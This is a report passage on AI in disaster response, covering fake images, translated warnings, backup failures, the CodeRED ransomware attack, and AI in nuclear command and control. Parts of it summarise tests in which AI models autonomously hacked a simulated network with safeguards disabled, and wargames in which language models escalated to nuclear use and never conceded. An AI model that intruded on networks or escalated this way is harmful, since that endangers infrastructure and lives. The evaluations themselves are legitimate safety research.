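The group that saw disasters and other news subjects missed most of the fakes. When the pictures had passed through apps, this group identified only 23% of the fakes at first and 42% after seeing a few examples. The everyday set included fakes from older, weaker generators, so subject matter may not explain the whole gap between the two groups. The study also doesn't report a separate score for disasters.

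The analysts were better at finding fakes but wrongly rejected about a third of the real photographs. This could be a serious problem for an emergency office, where most pictures may be genuine. If an office received 1,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, staff with the analysts' error rates would flag 78 fakes and about 297 genuine pictures. Only about one in five flagged pictures would be fake.

In half an hour of training, an expert showed the analysts common flaws in AI pictures, such as waxy skin and impossible objects, and taught them that real photographs can have flaws too. The training raised their accuracy on real pictures by about 14 percentage points, although the true gain could be anywhere from 1 to 28. Their accuracy on fakes hardly changed. In the imaginary office, a 14-point gain would cut the number of genuine pictures wrongly flagged from 297 to about 170. The analysts had unlimited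 time, and the AI pictures came from generators available by 2024, so staff who face newer fakes during a disaster may do worse.

Comparing a picture with independent evidence, as Network Rail did, is safer than relying on detection software because it works however realistic the fake is. The best of 17 detectors that Li and colleagues tested was about 90% accurate overall. Another caught 98% of original AI pictures but less than 1% after they had passed through apps. A detector that an agency tested only on clean files could fail on the pictures that residents send.

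### Genuine evidence that people dismiss

Fakes can also discredit real suffering. After heavy rain flooded thousands of tents in Gaza in early November 2026, social media users shared a picture of a film crew around a flooded tent as proof that the media were staging scenes of children in distress. Driver explains in *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship* that the picture was AI-generated. Officials or donors who believed such a picture might send less help, but there is no sign yet that this one affected any aid.

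People's statements about how they would judge a doubtful picture are weak evidence that they reject genuine ones. Li and colleagues see signs of a wider "crisis of trust". In their study, 89% of the group that saw news subjects said they would assume a picture was AI-generated if they could not decide whether it was real. But that group's answers in the test suggest the opposite, since it labelled about 70% of all its pictures as real, although half were fake. Overconfidence does not fully explain this, because participants across both groups were at least somewhat certain of only 38% of their answers about pictures that had passed through apps.

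These experiments also don't show whether people who have seen many fakes become less likely to obey a genuine warning. A warning comes from a named agency and tells people what to do, so they may judge it more by their trust in the agency than by how it looks. Researchers could test this by showing fake disaster videos to some participants but not others, then measuring how both groups respond to the same genuine warning.

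### Translating warnings and answering rumours

AI can also improve the information people receive. According to Bittle's article on AI alerts, emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out things they assume everyone knows. A language model can redraft a warning in plain words within seconds. In University of Texas research on a multilingual emergency chatbot, people often found AI-written messages more credible than human-written ones (Texas Connect, 2025). This is useful if the message is correct, but it would also make a wrong message more convincing.

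Translation probably has the clearest benefit, because someone who can't read a warning gets little from it. The US National Weather Service has trained language models on weather terms and began officially issuing AI-translated Spanish versions of its main hurricane products in the 2025 season. *From Binary to Bilingual* (2025) also describes a website with forecasts in Vietnamese and other languages. The website carries a notice that the service "cannot guarantee the accuracy of the converted text". An error in a translated warning could send people the wrong way, and English-speaking forecasters might not notice it.

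Leaving warnings untranslated may be worse, however. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook's automatic translation turned a Spanish weather post into incorrect English. If an agency doesn't translate its warnings, many people will rely on general tools like Facebook's, which the agency can neither test nor correct. Few local offices could afford human translators for every language around the clock, so the fairest comparison for the service's AI translations is with those tools or with no translation at all.

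AI could also help officials respond to rumours. Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster* describes a study by Komendantova and Erokhin, who argue that AI tools can save responders time and help them decide what to deal with first. Health agencies used chatbots to answer questions during the COVID-19 pandemic. These arguments and examples do not show whether fewer people believed a rumour or more people reached safety.

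The same tools could sort the public's reports of floods and trapped people. If an agency let the software delete suspected fakes, it would also lose some genuine calls for help, so using the software only to decide which reports staff check first would be safer. Agencies could test this by mixing real reports from a past disaster with new fakes and counting how many genuine calls the software puts at the bottom of the list.

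## What happens when the systems fail during the emergency?

To check a doubtful report against other evidence, as Network Rail did in Lancaster, staff need working phones, cameras and databases. A disaster can stop all of these at once. A storm may cut a town's electricity and internet just when the most people are calling for help. An agency may then discover that its backup systems all depend on the same company.

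### Why backups fail together

Suppose a county can warn residents by phone call, text message, email, app and website, and each system is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all five are down together only one time in 10 billion (0.01 to the fifth power). If all five run on one cloud service and fail only when it does, they are down together 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year.

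A shared cloud service is also dangerous when it causes only a tenth of each system's failures. All five systems would still fail together about 0.1% of the time, which is 10 million times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

A single tool can also depend on several services, any of which can fail. If it needs the local internet, its supplier's servers and another company's product, and each works 99% of the time, the tool works only about 97% of the time.

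Most AI products for emergency managers depend on an internet connection, the supplier's servers or another product. Of the 1,179 products that Jensen and colleagues identified, about 78% need a continuous internet connection, 11% can tolerate short interruptions and 10% work fully offline. Suppliers deliver 88% as cloud services, so a county with working internet can still lose a tool if the supplier's servers go down. One in five depend on another product and stop working if it fails. If products from different companies use the same language model, an event like the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 could stop several of them on the same day.

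Help may be hard to get at night, since 68% of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical support. The RAND team relied almost entirely on public information, so it may have missed companies that offer this support without advertising it. The figures also describe products on the market, and the ones agencies use may be more or less robust.

Jensen and colleagues suggest asking suppliers how much uptime they guarantee and whether their servers are in different regions. A 99.9% guarantee still allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, all of which could come during a hurricane.

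### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers from attack. Computers that installed the update crashed, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. A programming error caused the crashes, and there is no sign that AI was to blame. But governments now buy products like Falcon as AI, and Jensen and colleagues list Falcon among the AI tools that protect critical infrastructure.

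The CrowdStrike update hit less than 1% of Windows computers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). Many of them belonged to organisations that people rely on in an emergency. Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024) reports that 41 US states used CrowdStrike.

In Phoenix and Portland, people could still reach 911, but staff had to write down the details because their dispatch computers were down. In Columbus, Ohio, firefighters could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles. Staff at the New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications (2024) could see calls arriving but could not answer them. The division turned to its backup systems and restored normal service about three hours later.

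The Anchorage Daily News (2024) reports that Alaska's 911 service was down for about seven hours, at least intermittently in some places. Police gave out other numbers to call. The outage itself increased demand in Wasilla, where so many people called 911 to see whether it was working that they overwhelmed the dispatchers.

The CrowdStrike outage also disrupted hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, detected through an existing project that scanned hospitals' internet-facing systems for signs of ransomware attacks. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly concerned patient care, including health records, medical imaging and fetal monitoring. Most hospitals whose recovery could be timed from scans of their internet addresses were back within six hours,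 but about 8% had outages of more than two days.

These scans can't show whether staff worked around the problem or whether any patient was harmed. The study covered only hospitals that use one company's records software, so the share affected nationally may have been different.

Emergency services coped partly because much else still worked that day, including phone networks and the federal system for sending public alerts. If a hurricane had been flooding roads at the same time, technicians would have struggled to reach the broken computers, and dispatchers would have had many more calls to write down.

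The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents, which can act unpredictably and very fast inside systems that are already complicated. The paper relies largely on analogy, so it is better at explaining how an AI accident could spread than at showing how often one will happen. The CrowdStrike failure fits the pattern, because the company sent the faulty update to millions of computers at once.

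CrowdStrike later told Congress that it had improved its testing and begun releasing updates gradually. If a company first sends an update to 1% of computers and waits a few hours, a similar error will crash far fewer of them. An emergency agency could ask its supplier to take the same precaution when replacing the model behind an AI tool.

### The CodeRED ransomware attack

Local governments use the CodeRED service to call, text and email residents about evacuations, severe weather and other dangers. The City of Cambridge's *Cambridge Public Safety Agencies Issue CodeRed Emergency Notification System Update* (2025) says that thousands of American agencies subscribe to it.

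A criminal group entered CodeRED's older platform as early as 31 October 2025. On 10 November it deployed ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner can't use them. These dates come from the company's investigation, which St. Mary's County Government's *CodeRED Emergency Notification System Incident* (2026) summarises. The company never reopened the platform.

After the attack, many agencies also lost access to IPAWS, the national alert service that should have been their backup. FEMA runs IPAWS, which can send an alert to every suitable mobile phone in an area, whether or not its owner has signed up. These agencies used CodeRED's software to reach it, and FEMA sensibly cut off their access because criminals could have used it to send false alerts.

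Each place's options then depended on what it had arranged beforehand. Muller's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) explains that officials in Beltrami County, Minnesota, could ask the state to send mobile phone alerts for them, but this was slower, and they had no way to place automatic calls. The county could also use television, radio and its website. The South Carolina Emergency Management Division's *SCEMD Issues Notice About Emergency Notification System Offline* says that the state and its local agencies could still reach IPAWS through other software. In Texas, the City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) says that the city was activating backup procedures to keep sending alerts.

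Weld County, Colorado, had a long-standing agreement for a neighbouring county to send its alerts. Weld County's *CodeRED Alert System offline; no impacts to 9-1-1* (2025) reports that on 14 November, four days after the shutdown, the supplier's representative for the county had still not returned its calls or emails. These notices describe what agencies were ready to do, so they don't show how well the fallbacks would have worked in a large disaster.

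Replacing CodeRED took months in some places. St. Mary's County, Maryland, approved a different supplier on 6 January 2026. In California, the City of Long Beach's *Alert Long Beach Emergency Notification System Restored on New Secure Platform* (2026) announced on 26 February that the city's service was back, more than three months after the attack. Long Beach had used an alternative system in the meantime.

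An attack like this may also weaken trust in real warnings. Muller told Beltrami residents to end any CodeRED call or message claiming to be from the county. That was good advice at the time, but a resident who remembers it may hang up on a real warning from the next system.

### Cheaper attacks and faster repairs

The criminals who attacked CodeRED may not have used AI, but AI could make similar attacks much cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The table combines these results with times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

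| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | – |

The institute had spent five months building the network with a security firm and had not deliberately left a way in. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

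The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions against concluding from the result that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

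However, many emergency offices are probably easier targets than the test network. An office with one employee is unlikely to have a security team watching at night either. Criminals who once ignored a small county might attack it if each attempt cost only a few hundred dollars. They can also run open models without the developer's safeguards.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). One attack tool was reportedly used in an incident at the European Commission. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, so agencies can still prevent many attacks by fixing known problems promptly. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

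AI also helps defenders because it can find software flaws before criminals do. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of Linux, an operating system that many servers use, fixed more than a thousand in one month. But these fixes protect an office only after it installs them.

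Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from a mistake. An attacker may not care if their software breaks something on a stranger's network, but a county that lets an AI agent alter its live 911 system could cause the outage it is trying to prevent.

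If AI finds flaws quickly, agencies need to install fixes quickly too. But the CrowdStrike update showed that when a security company updates all its customers' computers at once, a single faulty update can crash many of them. A dispatch centre could reduce the risks of both delay and faulty updates by updating half its computers first and the rest a few hours later. If the update fails, staff can still take calls on the computers that haven't been updated.

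### If power or chips are gone for months

The CrowdStrike and CodeRED failures left electricity and most communications intact. A long power failure would be much worse, because data centres and phone masts would shut down as their batteries and generator fuel ran out. Most AI tools would then stop working, even in a county office that still had power.

If the internet and power grid failed, a small language model on a laptop could still translate a leaflet or search a stored medical manual, and a modest solar panel could power the laptop. But the model would have no information about which bridge collapsed yesterday unless someone entered it. An AI flood model would also be much less useful without current rainfall and river measurements, which usually arrive over the networks that had failed.

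AI might help shorten or limit a power failure. Jensen and colleagues list products designed to predict storm outages days ahead, so utilities can position repair crews, and others designed to manage solar panels, batteries and generators when the main grid fails. A hospital that relied on AI to manage its generators would need to know whether its staff could run them by hand if the AI failed.

Losing the supply of new chips would cause a slower decline, because existing computers would keep working. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of a government's servers broke down each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about 77% after five years and 60% after ten. That would give it time to decide which services to keep. A government that rented its computing from a cloud company would have to compete with the company's other customers, unless its contract already gave it priority.

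### Fallbacks that work

A good fallback does not depend on the system it replaces. If an alert app's cloud service fails, a second app on the same service will fail too, but a battery-powered radio can still work. After the CodeRED attack, an expert quoted in CPO Magazine recommended local radio, weather radio, sirens and pre-approved social media posts as backups, along with drills for "alert system failure". Social media needs the internet, so sirens and radio are safer for a storm that may cut the connection. The Douglas County Sheriff's Office in Colorado also planned to use door-to-door visits, which can reach people without phones but need many staff.

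The fallback also has to handle the busiest hours. Suppose 20 dispatchers normally spend four minutes on each call, so they can take 300 calls an hour. If writing on paper raises this to six minutes, they can take only 200. That would be enough on a quiet night with 150 calls an hour, but not in a flood with 400. The centre would need extra staff or an agreement to pass calls to another county, preferably one with a different software supplier.

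Paper procedures may work for a night but not for a month. Hospitals that resort to them after a cyberattack use them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. The review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it could no longer check its digital records of which instruments were sterile. Staff elsewhere posted on social media about broken pagers, doors and laboratory fridges. These posts are weaker evidence than an investigation, but they suggest that hospitals should look well beyond patient records for hidden dependencies on computer systems.

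Drills are the best way to find such problems and keep up manual skills that fade when software does the work. An agency could turn off its dispatch software or AI tools for a full shift of a simulated disaster, including the busiest hour, and measure how many calls staff handled and how many addresses they got wrong. It should also bar staff from calling the supplier during the drill, since Weld County could not get an answer from its supplier when it needed one.

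Staff should practise restoring their data as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that the supplier rebuilt its service from a backup dated 31 March 2025, more than seven months before the attack, so some residents' accounts were missing. A resident who had signed up that summer might have expected warnings but received none. A county can prevent this by saving its own copy of the contact list every week on a computer the supplier does not control.

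## Would AI make a nuclear crisis easier or harder to manage?

A president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way has very little time to find out whether the warning is right. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command, Hays (2026) puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for missiles from another continent and only minutes for some launched from submarines or from nearby.

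An American warning would probably begin with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine. Radars on the ground then look for the missile itself. Commanders want both kinds of evidence because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Officials hold secure conference calls, first to assess the warning, then to coordinate a response and finally to send any orders. The president, who alone can authorise a nuclear strike, chooses from prepared options and confirms the order with codes on a card. Launch crews check the order before acting on it.

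Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, officers need five minutes to assess the warning, and an order takes five more to reach the crews and take effect. The president then has 15 minutes to decide. If the missile takes only ten minutes, the president has none. (Apart from the total warning time, these numbers are invented.) The deadline matters only to a leader who wants to launch before the missile lands. The United States deliberately keeps it unclear whether it would launch by then or wait.

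### Warning, advice and launch

AI could enter this chain at three points, and the risks differ at each. The first is detection, where computers have helped since the 1950s, when an American air defence network used them to process radar data. Newer tools use machine learning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other tools could compare a launch's heat with that of known missiles, or detect when a broken sensor is sending strange readings.

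AI could also advise leaders by summarising intelligence, estimating a rival's intentions or drawing up options for the president. Errors in this advice are harder to catch than errors in missile detection, because an officer can check a suspected missile against radar but has no instrument that measures a rival's intentions.

The last is the launch decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows how much the promises vary. The United States, Britain and France promise human involvement in actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out, while India's statement covers only the decision. The states have not agreed on what human control means in practice, and some of their promises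 would allow a president to decide in four minutes from a single AI-written summary.

The Soviet Union came closer to automatic launch with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which it built to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, believes it would launch the remaining missiles by itself. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, say it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official, so a person would still decide.

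Schwartz and Horowitz also found a reason why a government might want to automate its nuclear threats. They asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any country that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A leader might hesitate to carry out a threat that would bring retaliation, but an automated system would carry it out anyway. The crisis was imaginary, and a real government would also have to convince its rivals that nobody could switch the system off. Still, governments may be most tempted to break their promises of human control when they most want to frighten a rival.

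Outsiders cannot easily tell how much nuclear command already uses AI. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are not adopting AI for nuclear decisions at all. These claims could all be true if the command uses AI to analyse data but not to recommend a strike.

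### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. Officials held a first conference to assess the threat, but not the next one, at which they would have planned a response.

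On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new and untrustworthy, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile engines. Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, which may overstate his role, because he could not order a launch and more senior officers would also have had a chance to doubt the warning.

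Better software might have prevented the 1983 alarm by learning what reflected sunlight looks like. It would probably have helped less in 1979, because exercises are meant to resemble real attacks as closely as possible, and a classifier that received only the exercise data could have been very confident and wrong. Officers could check a separate source, which helped. In 1983, Petrov also used his knowledge of how the United States would be likely to start a war, which was not in the sensor data.

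### How many alarms would be real?

Real attacks are so rare that even an extremely accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a warning system examines 10,000 signals a year, wrongly raises an alarm for one in 10,000 of them and never misses an attack. It produces one false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, there are about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. The table shows how this ratio changes under other invented assumptions.

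| Situation | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---:|
| One system in an ordinary year | 1,000 |
| AI makes false alarms ten times rarer | 100 |
| A second, independent sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000 | 1 |
| The second sensor shares software with the first and wrongly confirms one in ten | 100 |
| One system during a crisis week with a 1% chance of attack | 2 |

Adding a second independent sensor helps much more than making the first one ten times better. But if the same AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in the model could make both falsely indicate an attack. A military that adds AI to its warning system therefore has good reason to keep at least one source that does not use it.

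Fewer false alarms could also change how staff react to them. Officers who see one a year learn that alarms are usually wrong. If AI reduced false alarms to one a decade, about 99% of all alarms would still be false, but an officer who had never seen one before might find it much harder to doubt.

The same alarm is more likely to be real during a war scare than in calm times, but in the crisis example it is still twice as likely to be false as true. It would also reach leaders who already expected an attack.

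No one can measure how well such a system would detect a real attack, either. Militaries have records of many missile tests and of conventional missiles fired in wars, so engineers can train software to recognize a missile. But no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so engineers have to use simulated attacks. A real attack might differ from the simulations because the attacker would try to deceive the sensors.

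### The case for using AI

Supporters mostly argue that AI could give leaders better information in the same few minutes. Hays suggests that clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences with more people. In the earlier example, software that cut the assessment from five minutes to two would give the president 18 minutes instead of 15, or three minutes instead of none, and three minutes is enough to ask another radar station for its readings.

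Ford, a former senior American arms control official, argues for using AI to advise the president on nuclear options. The president probably has a fairly limited set of prepared strikes to choose from, and staff would struggle to change a plan within minutes, for example to spare a city. AI might adapt the plan and estimate how many civilians the new version would kill. Ford argues that AI should be compared with the help the president would actually have in those minutes, which would not include a large team of experts with days to think.

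This is a reasonable argument if the estimates are right, but nobody could check them during the crisis. A tool that made a small nuclear strike look precise might also make a president more willing to order one.

Hays adds that software could model how a crisis might escalate and show leaders options they had missed. Staff could do much of this work before a crisis, when they have time to question the results. Other uses are less dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) sees opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but says that minimising catastrophic risk has to come first.

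Even Ford doubts that AI can judge how to deter a rival, because deterrence depends on the fears, values and politics of particular people. But Ford sees "some logic" in letting AI choose and strike targets by itself once an all-out nuclear war has begun, when the aim is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly. That would conflict with the promises of human control. It would also require software to judge that the war could no longer be stopped, and Ford thinks AI makes that kind of judgement badly.

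### The case against

In the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association head Kimball (2026) warns that leaders under stress may trust automated systems too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because he knew the system was new, and he might not have doubted a system with a long record of success.

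Competition could also use up the time that AI saves. If one country can assess a warning and respond in five minutes, its rival may feel it must do the same. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to conventional and nuclear command systems. It adds that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-written lists of options that leave out creative ones. Ford expects AI to widen the range of options instead. Researchers could test this by giving teams of advisers the same simulated crisis, some with the software and some without, and comparing the options they consider.

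Kimball also worries that AI could help find weapons that countries hide. Governments keep missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that enough will survive a first strike to retaliate. AI might combine many kinds of data to track them. A country that feared losing its hidden weapons could use them early in a crisis, or build more in advance, even if the tracking did not work. Kimball gives no example of a country that can already track a rival's forces well enough to put them at risk.

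Ford and Kimball agree that using AI to choose targets in a conventional war could lead to a nuclear one. Ford cites reports that the Pentagon's Project Maven lets an operator approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. An efficient plan might include a headquarters that controls both conventional and nuclear forces. The country under attack could then believe that a nuclear strike was starting and launch its own nuclear weapons while it still could. Ford thinks this risk may be much greater than the risk from AI inside nuclear command. It is also more immediate, because militaries already use AI to choose conventional targets.

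### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how LLMs behave when they play leaders or advise them. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models in this study are now several generations old.

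In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in more detail. Three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

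In every game, at least one side threatened to use nuclear weapons or prepared to. The table shows how often each model went further. Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones could destroy the rival's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
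| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

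GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios. The finding is still worrying because a real missile warning leaves very little time to respond, and a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might not stay cautious under one.

The games' design may have encouraged aggression, since every game ended with a winner and the scenarios gave one side a risk-tolerant leader. The models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, which a real president presumably would not do.

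*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from an American think tank and the company Scale AI, used simpler questions but many more of them. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences, such as ones raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. They ran each version five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

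Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The country being advised affected the answers more than the added sentences did. The average rate of nuclear answers was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in policy rather than bias.

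Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. That is compatible with fairly consistent answers, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time. More troubling, for 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that a second try might give the opposite advice. Asking several times and showing how the answers split would help, but consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

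Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a good adviser would suggest, such as asking for more information or sending a private message to the rival. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. Many of the models' own proposals combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. An earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China did compare LLMs with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but the game had no nuclear options.

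None of these experiments shows what would happen if a real leader received the advice. The leader would also hear from human advisers and could reject what the AI recommended. An agency's own system, with secret data and its own instructions, might behave differently from the public models. The Dutch civil servants followed algorithms no more readily than they followed human experts, but they were not responding to a missile warning, so that result may not apply either. A better experiment would present experienced officers and officials with a realistic simulated warning and give half of them AI advice that was sometimes wrong. It could then measure how often and how quickly they noticed the errors.

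### Safeguards

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Older reviews could usually assume that a system would behave as designed and could be tested properly, but neither assumption is safe for AI. Few people who build the most advanced models understand nuclear operations, and few nuclear officers understand the models.

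Such a review should cover more than the launch system, because an AI summary of intelligence can shape a decision even if the AI isn't connected to a missile. Reviewers could recreate the 1979 error by feeding realistic exercise data into a copy of the warning system and timing how long staff take to find the mistake. They could repeat the test whenever a supplier changes the model. But governments would have to show some of their most secret systems to people independent enough to criticise them, and the public could not easily judge whether they had done so.

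Kimball proposes "firebreaks", including a rule that AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to launch systems. This would prevent a software error from firing a missile directly, but an error could still lead a person to fire one. Kimball would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, which would rule out much of the help that Ford wants AI to give the president. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep command systems containing AI under human control. Kimball also wants these states to report regularly to a group of international experts.

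Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, a proposal that has little to do with AI but would give leaders the most time. A president who did not intend to launch before the missiles landed could wait to see whether the attack was real, which would remove most of the danger from a false alarm. The usual objection is that a country that waits could lose its land-based missiles and perhaps its leaders. Countries that keep most of their weapons on submarines have less to fear from waiting, unless AI makes those submarines easy to find.

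## Does evidence from ordinary disasters carry over to a global catastrophe?

The lessons governments have learned about AI from floods, storms and COVID-19 may not apply to a much larger catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a far deadlier pandemic.

### Risk factors and security factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes between events that could destroy humanity's future and conditions that make such events more likely. The encyclopedia entry *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe and a security factor as something that lowers it. War between great powers is a risk factor even if it kills relatively few people, because it could lead countries to build more destructive weapons or stop cooperating against other dangers. The same terms are useful for global catastrophes that humanity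 would survive.

A tool that saves lives in floods is not necessarily a security factor, because most floods would never have grown into a global catastrophe. It could even be a risk factor. Suppose an AI system saves 200 lives a year in ordinary disasters, but the government lets its manual procedures lapse because the system works so well. If this adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of mishandling a pandemic, at a cost of 5 million lives, the expected loss is 500 lives a year. Yet there is a 99.8% chance that the pandemic failure would not happen in the first 20 years, so the system's record would show only the lives it saved. (These numbers are invented.)

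Some benefits carry over. A government that sets up mobile payments for flood victims can use them in a pandemic, as Togo used mobile money during its lockdowns. There may also be indirect benefits. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of AI raising crop yields. If hunger makes war more likely and war makes an existential catastrophe more likely, better harvests could reduce the risk slightly. A flood forecast that saves a harvest might help in the same way, but the effect would be very hard to measure.

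### Disasters without precedent

A tool's good record in ordinary disasters is weaker evidence than it seems. If a tool has worked in 30 disasters out of 30, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Even that limit applies only if the next disaster resembles the first 30. Google's flood model did much worse on 100-year floods than on common ones, and a global catastrophe may differ from past disasters more than a rare flood differs from a common one.

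Distribution shift also affects human planners. An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and officials isolate everyone who develops symptoms. If a tenth of the spread comes from people without symptoms, each case leads to 0.3 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If half of the spread comes from them, each case leads to 1.5 new ones and the outbreak keeps growing. A model trained only on the first disease could confidently recommend the wrong policy for the second.

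Software that learns during a disaster depends less on data from past ones. Greece's Eva, for example, relied on recent border test results. But those tests needed working laboratories, which a government might not have in a worse disaster.

### When everyone needs help at once

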